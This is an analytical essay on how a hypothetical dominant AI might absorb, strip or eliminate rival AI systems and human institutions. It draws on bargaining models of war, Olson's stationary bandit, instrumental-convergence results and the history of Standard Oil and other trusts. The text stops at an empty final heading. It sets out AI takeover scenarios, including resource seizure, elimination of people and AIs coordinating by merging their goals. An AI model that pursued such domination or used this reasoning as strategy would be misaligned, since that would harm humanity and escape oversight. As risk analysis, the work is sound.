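# Absorption versus elimination: how a dominant AI might treat rival AI systems and human institutions

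## What is the difference between absorbing a rival and eliminating it?

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group of them acting as one, that no other actor or coalition could stop. None exists today. If one arose, its rivals would be the AI systems, firms, states and other institutions that had previously been able to resist or replace it. It could destroy them, take them over and put them to work, or leave them alone.

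Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom recur in discussions of this prospect. In 2014 he wrote that an actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes and builds on this definition. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could establish a singleton by using that advantage to take over and then keeping power.

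Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever hold such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a state would need a series of difficult technical successes to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI that could overwhelm opponents equipped with today's systems might still fail against opponents only slightly behind it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research institute RAND, simulated two competing economies thousands of times. In some runs the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. Whether an AI could beat its rivals is a separate question from what it would do with them afterwards.

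The existing vocabulary for that aftermath is rather coarse. Patell and Guest, for instance, use "trampling" to mean using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. The term could cover events as different as a takeover in which every citizen lives and most officials keep their jobs, and the death of the country's population.

### Five outcomes

Suppose the rival is a company whose AI designs medicines, and suppose the dominant AI is far stronger.

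- *Accommodation* leaves the rival independent. The dominant AI buys the company's designs at the market price, or never gets in touch.
- *Co-optation* wins over the rival's leaders or members with a share of the gains. The dominant AI offers the directors a tenth of the computing power it controls if they will take its orders, and they accept.
- *Absorption with the structure kept* puts the rival under new control and leaves it running. The dominant AI seizes the company's accounts and passwords. The same staff and the same medicine AI go on working together, on projects that the dominant AI picks.
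- *Stripping* means taking the useful parts and discarding the rest. The dominant AI copies whatever lets the medicine AI predict how molecules bind, moves the chips to its own data centres and shuts everything else down.
- *Elimination* ends the rival's existence, by killing, deleting, dissolving or expelling it. The dominant AI erases every copy of the medicine AI, winds up the company and keeps nothing.

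Absorption covers any case in which the rival comes under the dominant party's control and some of it keeps working. Co-optation is a kind of absorption in which the dominant party gives the rival something in return. Stripping is a borderline case between absorption and elimination, because parts of the rival remain but it would be odd to say that the rival itself does.

Software companies already do milder versions of these things to one another. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought the coding-tool company Cursor in August 2026 and dropped its name that autumn. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product kept the "agent harness" that had made it popular, the software through which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the harness now also powers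 SpaceX's own terminal tool, which works with models from competitors such as Anthropic and Google. SpaceX absorbed Cursor but kept much of its structure, and reused part of it in its own software.

Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, was split between two companies in July 2025. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and some key engineers. Three days later a smaller firm, Cognition, bought what remained. Google's deal looks like stripping, except that Google paid and the rest of the company found a buyer. Cognition's purchase looks like ordinary absorption.

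Accommodation is not necessarily the kindest outcome, because rivals can keep everything they have and still become insignificant. When all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. Forethought considers what would happen if advanced AI made larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. A country or trading bloc that began with more than half of world output could then come to produce over 99 per cent of it without attacking anyone. To do so, it would have to stop the others from copying its technology, which Forethought thinks would be hard.

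The outcome can also change over time. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes how Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. Their alliance would have looked like a partnership in 1521 but a conquest a generation later, so anyone judging a takeover needs to state which point in time they are judging.

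### What can survive a takeover

A rival consists of four things that can survive separately. Its members may be people or running AI systems. Its assets and skills include money, land, chips, data and know-how. Its organisation is the offices, rules and habits through which the members work together. Its aims are the purposes that the other three serve.

Accommodation preserves a rival's members, assets and skills, organisation, and aims, while thorough elimination preserves none of them. Outcomes in between can preserve almost any combination. When a court dissolves a company, the organisation ends but the employees are unharmed. Stripping preserves assets and skills, and perhaps a few members. Absorption that keeps the rival's structure can replace its aims while preserving the other three.

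That last combination is easy to overlook because outsiders see little change. It is also the most likely outcome when a takeover meets no resistance. Workers, chips and a functioning chain of command are useful to a new owner with almost any goal, but the rival's old aims are useful only where they agree with the owner's or where the members would stop working without them.

Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker with a long record of political campaigning, shows how such a loss can happen even where a contract forbids it. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to preserve its social mission (MPR News, 2025). The factories, recipes and brand continued, but the mission became the subject of a long dispute. In 2025 the company sued, alleging that Unilever had fired its chief executive in retaliation for its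 activism. By January 2026, when the parent was the Magnum Ice Cream Company, six of the board's eight members had gone. A nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, forced out three of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

Whether the aims are lost remains in dispute. The co-founder Ben Cohen accuses Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). In August 2026 a federal judge threw out major portions of the lawsuit against Unilever (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses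 most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Ten days after the ruling, Mirza (2026) reported the addition of three independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (*Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). A written guarantee, a board and a court have kept the question open for a quarter of a century, but a dominant AI would by definition answer to no court.

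Changing a rival's aims can be much quicker when the rival is an AI, because it can be retrained in a way that a company's workforce can't. The search company Perplexity took DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download, and trained it further so that it would stop avoiding subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples of sensitive topics, and separate benchmarks on which the retrained model did mathematics and reasoning as well as the original. The retraining removed one disposition without losing these skills, but that disposition was only a small part of what an AI might aim at, and DeepSeek kept its own copy unaltered.

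A conqueror may not always be able to separate a rival's skills from its aims. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent might come to control everything, raises the case of whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Such a mind might contain no distinct set of skills that a conqueror could copy without also copying what the mind wants. The conqueror would then have to take both the skills and the aims, or neither.

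### Other AIs, and people

The medicine company contained an AI and a human staff, and a dominant AI would have no particular reason to treat them alike. How it would treat other AI systems is therefore a separate question from how it would treat people and their institutions. Estimates of how many people would die after an AI takeover are relevant only to the second question.

A dominant AI might treat rival AIs and humans differently partly because software can be copied and people cannot. *Paths to singleton* observes that much of a human's productive capacity is inseparable from the person. Someone who kills a rival can take the rival's land and tools but loses the ability to use them as the rival did. An AI that seizes another AI's hardware can run copies of itself on it and reuse any insights it can extract from the other's code. A dominant AI might therefore gain a rival AI's skills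 without keeping the rival, but it would need living humans if it wanted human skills. This difference favours people only while their skills remain useful to an AI that may outperform them at nearly everything.

Rivals also differ in the danger they pose. A competing AI project that is a few months behind may catch up. Most human institutions could not, but a government that has nuclear weapons or controls the power supply could still be dangerous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of a decisive advantage could stop all other AI programs by threat or military action. If fully carried out, this would eliminate every rival AI project but could leave the surrounding population largely unchanged.

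Other differences have less predictable effects. Developers try to train their systems to care about people but have little reason to train them to care about a competitor's model. An AI with the aims its developers intended might therefore protect people and readily delete other AIs. A misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might find another AI easier to deal with than a parliament, particularly if the two AIs could merge their aims instead of fighting. People also need farmland, water and a tolerable climate, so an AI could eliminate them by using up the land and water or changing the climate, even if it never regarded them as rivals.

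An institution can also end, or lose its power, while the people in it remain. Every member of a legislature may survive after the legislature is gone, and a court may keep sitting with the same judges after someone else has begun to decide its cases.

### Why firms, empires and cells

There is no dominant AI to observe, so the evidence must come from other cases in which one party gained control of another. Takeovers of firms are the best documented, through contracts, prices and products, and they are relevant because the leading AI developers are firms. But a firm that buys a competitor is bound by laws it cannot rewrite. Empires often faced no higher authority, and they took over whole peoples with their own rulers, laws and beliefs, so they are the closest match for how a dominant AI might treat human institutions. However, conquerors needed the people they conquered to farm and pay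 taxes, and a dominant AI might not depend on humans in this way.

The longest record of absorption comes from cells. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell, an arrangement biologists call endosymbiosis. More than a billion years later, biologists can list what the absorbed bacteria kept. This case can be used to study what prolonged dependence does to the weaker party, but not bargaining or foresight, because neither party planned anything or made a promise.

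All three records are biased because they mostly preserve cases in which something survived. A company bought by a competitor leaves products, staff and a price, but one that a competitor drove out of business early may leave only a line in a bankruptcy register. Peoples whom a conqueror wiped out wrote no account of it. For every bacterium that settled inside another cell, an unknown but surely enormous number were eaten, and those left no descendants whose genes could be sequenced.

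Kokotajlo anticipates a related complaint, that he picked only conquerors who won. He replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so few comparable attempts could have failed unnoticed. His reply is fair for the victors, but it does not address the defeated, whose chances of appearing in the record depended on how the victors treated them. A simple count of known cases will therefore overstate how common absorption was, and probably how gentle. It will also miss many cases of accommodation, because when a strong party leaves a weak one alone, there is seldom an event to record.

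## Why would the stronger side ever spare a rival?

A party that could destroy its rival may have two selfish reasons to hold back. It might lose more in the fight than it would gain, or the rival might be more useful to it alive. Political scientists developed the first argument by studying wars between states, and the economist Mancur Olson developed a version of the second for rulers and their subjects. Both arguments require only that the stronger side weigh gains against losses, so it need not be human. It is much less certain that an AI's gains and losses would also favor restraint.

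### What a fight would cost

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides want, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it ends in.

In his model, two sides divide a prize worth 1, which could be territory or computing power. If they fight, the stronger side wins everything with probability *p*, and the weaker side wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Either way, the stronger side loses *a* from fighting and the weaker side loses *b*, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to the stronger side and 1 − *p* − *b* to the weaker.

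Suppose they split the prize peacefully and the stronger side gets a share *x*. It prefers this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. The weaker side gets 1 − *x*, which it prefers to war if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This range is *a* + *b* wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting, so an acceptable split exists whenever fighting causes losses.

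Suppose the stronger side would win a war nine times out of ten, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 85 per cent of the prize to the stronger side and 5 per cent to the weaker, so both prefer any deal that leaves the weaker side with between 5 and 15 per cent. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, that range falls to between 0 and 6 per cent. War would then be worth −4 per cent of the prize to the weaker side, so it would rather hand over everything than fight.

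The weaker side can get at most (1 − *p*) + *a*, its chance of winning plus the damage it can inflict. Its own losses, *b*, don't protect it, and a large *b* only makes it willing to accept less. Bargaining therefore protects only those who can inflict damage. Nobody could stop a dominant AI, so *p* would be close to 1 and a rival's share would depend almost entirely on *a*. A government whose nuclear weapons survived the first strike could still make *a* large, but a village or an obsolete AI model running on hardware that the dominant AI controls could not.

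There is a partial exception. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what a side stands to win, so *a* can be large even when a side expects hardly any damage, if it also has little to gain. The stronger side might therefore spare a rival that owns nothing worth taking.

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a bargain is still possible. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

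### When power is about to shift

The same difficulty arises when both sides expect the balance of power to change. The stronger side may later have no reason to keep a promise it makes now. This commitment problem can make war rational even when both sides know each other's strength and would prefer peace.

In Fearon's version with many periods, the prize is an income of 1 per period for ever, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. Suppose each side values next period's income at 95 per cent of this period's, so the whole stream is worth 20. Suppose also that the stronger side has a 0.90 chance of winning today and a 0.99 chance from the next period onwards, and that a war costs each side a one-time 0.05.

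If the weaker side fights now, it has a one-in-ten chance of winning an income stream worth 20, which comes to 1.95 after subtracting the cost of fighting. If it waits, the stronger side can give it at most 1 today, the whole of this period's income. After the shift, the stronger side will demand 99.25 per cent of each period's income, because the weaker side will accept the remaining 0.75 per cent rather than fight. That remainder is worth about 0.14 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.14, so the weaker side does better by starting a war it will probably lose.

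Both sides could have done better with a permanent split of 90 to 10, which would be worth 18 to the stronger side and 2 to the weaker, against 17.95 and 1.95 from fighting. But nothing would hold the stronger side to that split after the shift. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not fear an attack.

A one-off loss of 0.05 is tiny compared with a stream worth 20, so it makes war look rather too attractive. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of all income from then on. If the stronger side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the weaker side attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, provided it cares enough about the future. With a rise of 9 percentage points, the weaker side attacks if war would destroy 5 per cent of all income, because it can expect 9.5 per cent of the total by fighting now and only about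 6 per cent by waiting. If war would destroy 10 per cent, it can expect 9 per cent by fighting and nearly 11 per cent by waiting, so peace holds. Powell traces several apparently different causes of war to one mechanism, a shift in power that is large and rapid compared with what fighting would destroy.

On this account, the weaker side strikes, while the rising side has good reason to keep the peace until it has finished rising. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan did not behave this way in the Second World War, so the pattern is not a reliable rule for states. Still, it suggests that an AI's peaceful conduct while growing would be poor evidence of what it would do later. Governments and competing developers that understood this would have a reason to act early, and if they acted and lost, they would have nothing left to bargain with.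 A commitment problem can therefore lead to a rival's elimination even when both sides would have preferred a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied Fearon's model to a possible war between AI and humanity.

A rising power can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory might allow its neighbours matching gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI systems able to verify one another's internal workings could make promises that states cannot. Some researchers have also proposed that AIs could merge their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that describe their goals. But the ability to make binding promises would also let an AI make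 binding threats. Clifton worries about a race in which each side tries to commit to its demands before the other does, as in the game of Chicken, where a driver wins by visibly throwing out the steering wheel.

An advantage to striking first makes bargains harder to keep. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because each party can punish a betrayal next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. In the model, no split is safe if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than *a* + *b*. With the values of *a* and *b* used above, an increase of more than 10 percentage points is enough. Two AIs that could each disable the other by attacking first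 might well be in that position.

Peace can also be expensive for the stronger side. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell uses the letter to illustrate a cause of war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If two patient sides each spend 4 per cent of the total on guarding against the other, and a war would destroy only 5 per cent, at least one of them prefers to fight and be rid of the expense. This is perhaps the most direct reason for a dominant AI not to leave a capable rival alone.

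Peace also does not mean that the rival stays intact. In 1996 Fearon considered bargaining over sources of power, where each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. According to Powell's account of the result, the weaker side never fights as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger side keeps making demands that leave its rival indifferent between giving way and fighting. War becomes possible when a single concession changes those odds sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. An AI developer that gave up its chips a few at a time could lose much of its independence even though fighting was never better than giving way.

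### What the two sides do not know

Everything so far assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose instead that the stronger side thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, while the weaker side puts its own chance at 20 per cent. If each side expects to lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of the prize by fighting, the stronger side will demand at least 90 per cent of the prize and the weaker side at least 15 per cent. Those demands add up to 105 per cent, so no bargain is possible.

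Two rational parties could in principle resolve such a disagreement by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they fail to do so because each gains by misleading the other. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not just announce this, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

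Uncertainty about how much a rival is willing to suffer has a similar effect. If the stronger side demands more, it gains more if the rival gives in, but the rival is more likely to fight. Its best demand therefore usually carries some risk of war. Weak parties know this, and Fearon notes that a small nation may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, which only makes sense if it expects to survive the defeat.

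Powell doubts that ignorance explains the longest and most destructive conflicts. After a few years of civil war each side usually understands the other fairly well, yet the fighting continues. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. The balance between ignorance and the commitment problem as causes of conflict could change for AI systems. An AI's abilities are harder to count than tanks, which makes misjudgement likely at first. An AI that could inspect a rival's code might remove most of the uncertainty, but the commitment problem would remain.

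### Keeping subjects productive

Once a side has won, how it treats the loser depends less on the threat of resistance than on what the loser can produce. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continuously while the bandits would rob them and soon move on.

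Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce little. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory and expects to stay can collect every year, so he gains by leaving his subjects enough to make work worthwhile. Suppose a territory would produce 100 units if untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit. A tax of 90 per cent then brings in 9 units, whereas 50 per cent brings in 25, the most the ruler can get.

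He also gains by protecting his subjects and building what they need. A ruler who collects a third of all income will keep spending on roads or policing as long as each extra dollar raises national income by more than three dollars, because a third of the increase comes back to him. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But ranchers also slaughter cattle, and one who could earn more by using the land differently would have no reason to keep a herd.

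The argument depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who expects to last five years gains more by seizing a workshop worth 100 than by taxing it at 10 a year, but one who expects to last thirty years gains more by taxing it. Kings and dictators could die or be overthrown, so many of them confiscated property and repudiated debts. An AI that did not age and that nobody could overthrow might expect to last longer than any human ruler. But its promises would be no more enforceable than theirs. Olson observes that an autocrat cannot bind himself, because by definition he can overrule any judge. Subjects who fear confiscation invest less, so the ruler loses revenue even if he never intended to confiscate anything.

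Sparing a rival to rule it also makes economic sense only if the subjects produce more than they cost to keep. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to hold slaves or subjugate other bands, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to pay for guarding him. Agriculture made subjugation profitable. Advanced AI could make it unprofitable again if machines came to do the same work for less than the cost of feeding and supervising people.

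Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a further objection, that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser. Stalin and Mao were both stationary bandits, yet millions of taxpayers died under them. Olson does allow for rulers who want military power or prestige more than palaces, but such rulers still need revenue, and it is hard to see how those deaths helped to raise it. A long horizon gives a ruler a reason to spare his subjects only if he wants what they produce.

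### When the stronger side does not care

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to test whether an AI would ignore people if its goal had nothing to do with them. The model was meant to formalize an older argument that resources are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will try to acquire them.

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. A single agent acts in every region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. It assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values, and chooses the plan with the highest total. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region that returns any resources it used and yields new ones. Building solar panels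 is an example, because they use energy at first and later replace it.

Suppose the agent cares only about region 1 and has a plan that leaves region 2, where people live, untouched. It also has idle machinery that could cover region 2 in solar panels. Using the machinery would not disrupt the plan for region 1, and the agent is indifferent to what happens in region 2, so a plan that adds the panels is at least as good for the agent as the old one. If the extra power makes a better result possible in region 1, the new plan is strictly better, and the agent will not leave region 2 alone.

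Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent trades only while trade brings it more than taking by force. They are responding to writers who expect powerful AIs to behave well for the sake of the gains from trade, or to leave humanity alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. Abundance helps only if the agent has no use for more resources, and even then the agent has no reason to protect the region humanity occupies. They add that a region might not be safe even if the agent placed some value on its state, since the agent might value the region's resources more.

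The proof rests on strong assumptions. It models a single agent and treats people only as part of a region's state, without plans of their own. The number of possible states and actions is finite. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, which the paper admits is not entirely realistic. The agent always finds the best available plan, and only the final state counts. A real AI might be uncertain or have aims that do not divide neatly by region. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions the significance of several formal results, including this one. The mathematics is simple, and the dispute is over how closely an actual AI would resemble the agent in the model.

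Even if its assumptions hold, the result is evidence against accommodation but does not favour elimination over absorption. A region full of people who work and pay taxes is also a source of resources. The agent would keep them working or replace them with solar panels, depending on which brought in more.

### A worked comparison

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. In this example, the dominant party places no value on the rival for its own sake, but the rival's capacities are worth 100 to it. If it absorbs the rival, it keeps 80 per cent of that value, but loses 15 to monitoring and an expected 10 to revolt. If it eliminates the rival, it salvages 30 per cent and loses 10 in the fight. If it leaves the rival alone, it gains nothing and faces an expected loss of 20 from the threat the rival poses.

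| Option | Capacities worth 100 | Capacities worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb | 80 − 15 − 10 = 55 | 16 − 15 − 10 = −9 |
| Eliminate | 30 − 10 = 20 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Leave alone | −20 | −20 |

Absorption is easily the best choice when the rival's capacities are worth 100. In the right-hand column the rival is just as capable, but the dominant party can now build an equivalent for 20, so the original is worth at most 20 to it. All three options then produce a loss, and elimination produces the smallest. Elimination becomes better than absorption when the value falls below 30, because the extra half of the rival's capacities that absorption preserves is worth less than the extra 15 it costs.

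Five variables determine the result:

- *Usefulness* is how much the rival's capacities would add to whatever the dominant party is trying to do.
- *Replacement cost* is what the dominant party would pay to build those capacities for itself. It sets an upper limit on what the rival is worth, however useful the rival may be.
- *Monitoring cost* is the price of keeping an absorbed rival obedient, including expected losses from revolt. In the right-hand column it comes to 25, and absorption would beat elimination again if it fell below 20.
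- *Threat* is the harm to expect from a rival left independent. If it were below 4 in the right-hand column, leaving the rival alone would be the best option.
- *Cost of conflict* is what the rival can make its own destruction cost. Above 15 in the right-hand column, it would make absorption better than elimination.

The table leaves out trade, which could make an independent rival valuable. It also counts losses from fighting only under elimination, as if a rival would accept absorption without a fight. That may be roughly right, since a rival that expects to survive has less reason to fight to the end, but the rival has to believe the promise that it will survive. A dominant party that could not make that promise credible might have to fight a war before it could absorb anyone.

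A more capable AI would probably be better at replacing its rivals, which favours eliminating them, and at monitoring them, which favours absorbing them. The outcome could depend on which ability improved faster.

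## When do firms buy their competitors, and when do they ruin them?

In 1870 Standard Oil had about a tenth of the American oil-refining business. By 1879 it and its allies had at least nine-tenths. *Predatory Price Cutting*, a 1958 paper by the economist McGee, concluded that Standard had bought its rivals because buying them was cheaper than ruining them. For half a century most people had believed that Standard ruined them by cutting prices below cost in one town after another, then raising prices again once the local competitor had closed. McGee argued that this account made little economic sense and that the record of the 1911 trial that broke up the company did not support it.

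If McGee was right, even a ruthless firm will usually prefer absorption to elimination. Later studies of the sugar and tobacco trusts suggest that the two strategies are harder to separate than he thought.

### Why buying should cost less

A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by selling below cost has to serve the customers it takes from them. Suppose the dominant firm sells 75 million gallons of kerosene in a region and its rivals together sell 25 million. If the price falls to one cent a gallon below cost, the rivals lose $250,000 and the dominant firm loses $750,000. The rivals can also close for a while, leaving the dominant firm to make all the sales at a loss, and reopen when it raises the price. Even if they go bankrupt, somebody can buy one of their refineries cheaply and start it up again.

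The same is true of people. McGee thought that a rival's skilled managers and technicians might be harder to replace than its plant. He wrote that "short of murder", a firm could stop them from coming back as competitors only by hiring them, pensioning them off or giving them a share of the profits, and none of these works well with people the firm has just tried to bankrupt.

A purchase avoids these problems and brings monopoly profits at once. The buyer can therefore offer more than the business would be worth under competition, and both sides gain. Fearon's argument about war applies here too, because a fight destroys money that the two sides could have divided. McGee also argued that the dominant firm could offer the owner, as a bonus, whatever it was prepared to lose in a price war.

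He then searched the trial record for refiners whom Standard had forced out by cutting prices. He found none, but he did find many purchases. According to the government's own brief, Standard had acquired 223 businesses, including 123 refineries. Some sellers did very well. David Reighard sold Standard a refinery in 1886, built another in Pittsburgh and began a third in Philadelphia, then sold both of those to Standard too. The two had cost him between $200,000 and $250,000 each, and he received $50,000 in cash and trust certificates with a face value of more than $1.2 million. He said the bonus he had asked for equalled 15 or 20 years of profits.

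Standard Oil often co-opted its rivals' people as well as buying their plants. When it bought Scofield, Shurmer & Teagle, an old Cleveland rival, in 1901, it kept all but three of the employees. Walter Teagle, the son of the firm's head, also joined and later became president of Standard Oil of New Jersey.

A purchase that spared the owner could still eliminate most of what he had owned. Standard dismantled at least 75 of the 123 refineries and concentrated production in about 20 places. Lewis Emery, who called his Philadelphia refinery "first class in every sense", sold it for $275,000 and saw Standard take it apart.

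### Price wars that ended in a sale

The Supreme Court cited McGee's influential article in 1986 when it described predatory pricing as rarely tried and even more rarely successful. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, which is the only way to establish whether it sold at a loss. When a former employee described a price war and a current one denied it, McGee tended to treat the dispute as settled in Standard's favour.

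The economists James Dalton and Louis Esposito re-examined the same trial record in 2007 and found what they called considerable evidence of predatory pricing. By Leslie's account, a Standard manager acknowledged that the company had sold oil at a loss in Minnesota for most of 1903 and 1904. A federal investigation that McGee did not mention reported that in 1896 Standard's St. Louis company went from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents while attacking new competitors.

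Standard also had a way to avoid disproportionate losses in a price war. It collected reports on its rivals' shipments, some of them from bribed railway employees, and aimed its discounts at those rivals' customers. It often offered the discounts through companies it secretly owned, so its own customers kept paying full price. Competitors also did not always return as quickly as McGee expected. After the Rocky Mountain Oil Company lost a price war in Colorado in the 1890s, eleven years passed before new independent refineries opened in the region.

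It is still unclear how much price wars contributed to Standard's growth. Leslie concedes that Dalton and Esposito define predatory pricing so broadly that an efficient firm could be guilty of it without ever selling at a loss. Secret railway rebates make Standard's costs hard to calculate, and the federal investigators themselves thought its prices were "comparatively seldom" too low for it to make a profit. Standard probably did use predatory pricing at times, which McGee denied, but its main method was probably buying its competitors, as he argued.

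Those explanations are compatible, though. The price of a business depends on what its owner expects to earn by refusing to sell, and a price war changes that expectation. In the bargaining model of the previous section, heavy losses from fighting make the weaker side willing to accept less. Rockefeller seems to have understood this. In 1878 he wrote that refiners who had refused good prices deserved "a good sweating", and that it was "not money lost to us to have other people see them get it".

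A dominant firm must also deal with owners who refuse to sell. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein pointed out in 1996 that once refiners expected Standard to succeed, each had a reason to stay independent and enjoy the higher prices that Standard's monopoly would bring. The premium needed to persuade such owners can be enormous. Leslie notes that American Can, which was trying to monopolise tin cans, paid more than 25 times the market value for some factories.

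McGee had considered whether price wars could pay for themselves by making rivals cheaper to buy. He thought this very unlikely, because the rivals' owners would know that the low prices could not last, but he proposed testing it by looking at what buyers paid for businesses after an alleged price war. Malcolm Burns ran this test in 1986 on the American Tobacco Company, the trust that dominated the US tobacco industry from 1890 to 1911. He found that its price wars had lowered what it paid both for the firms it attacked and for firms it had not attacked.

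Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, apply a harder test by counting both what price wars cost and what they saved. They studied the Sugar Trust, which was formed in 1887 from 18 firms with 80 per cent of the industry's capacity and later reorganised as the American Sugar Refining Company. Sugar suits this test because every refinery used much the same process, so the cost of a pound of refined sugar is known fairly exactly. Major entries into the industry in 1889 and 1898 each set off a price war that lasted about two years, and the margin over cost was zero or negative for long stretches of both.

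The second war ended in 1900, when three refiners merged into a new company controlled by American Sugar's president, Henry Havemeyer. They received shares that paid them a combined total of about $424,000 a year. If they had thought prices would return to their pre-war level, they would have expected their refineries to make $4.5 million a year in profit. Even if they had thought competition would be fierce but ordinary, they would have expected $1.36 million, more than three times what they accepted.

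The price war cost American Sugar about $21 million in lost profits. Buying the refiners more cheaply returned 19 per cent a year on that sum under an optimistic assumption about what they would otherwise have demanded, and 4.4 per cent under a pessimistic one. The lower return would not have justified the war by itself. But the war may also have deterred newcomers. New independent capacity arrived afterwards at little more than half the earlier rate, and Genesove and Mullin estimate that this slowdown could have been worth a further 10 per cent a year, provided American Sugar controlled the merged company.

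By the middle of 1891, Havemeyer had secretly bought 45 per cent of the Philadelphia refinery whose opening had started the first war. He could have made peace then, but prices fell again that autumn. Three other Philadelphia refiners, believing the war would go on, sold out for shares worth $10.8 million. That was less than two and a half years of the profits they could have expected if they had known about the deal. Many of them learned of it only from court testimony in 1912.

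American Tobacco used the same deception more systematically. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, describes how the trust secretly owned Nall & Williams, a Louisville manufacturer that advertised that it had no connection with the trust. Nall & Williams also belonged to an association formed to protect independents from the trust. An American Tobacco executive told the firm to launch a brand against the Nashville Tobacco Works and to put sales before profit. In April 1906 the Nashville firm secretly sold out to the trust, which kept running it as a supposed independent. The trust closed as many as thirty of the other competitors it acquired.

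In these cases, ruin and purchase were parts of one strategy: a firm threatened to ruin a competitor, bought it at a price set by that threat, and then decided what to close. Court records probably understate how common this was. An owner who sells under pressure typically gives up the right to sue, as Bolton and colleagues observe, so the most successful price wars were the least likely to reach court. Among American cases that were litigated, one survey found attempted predatory pricing in 7 out of 23, and a later one found it in 27 out of 40.

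### What a price war tells a rival

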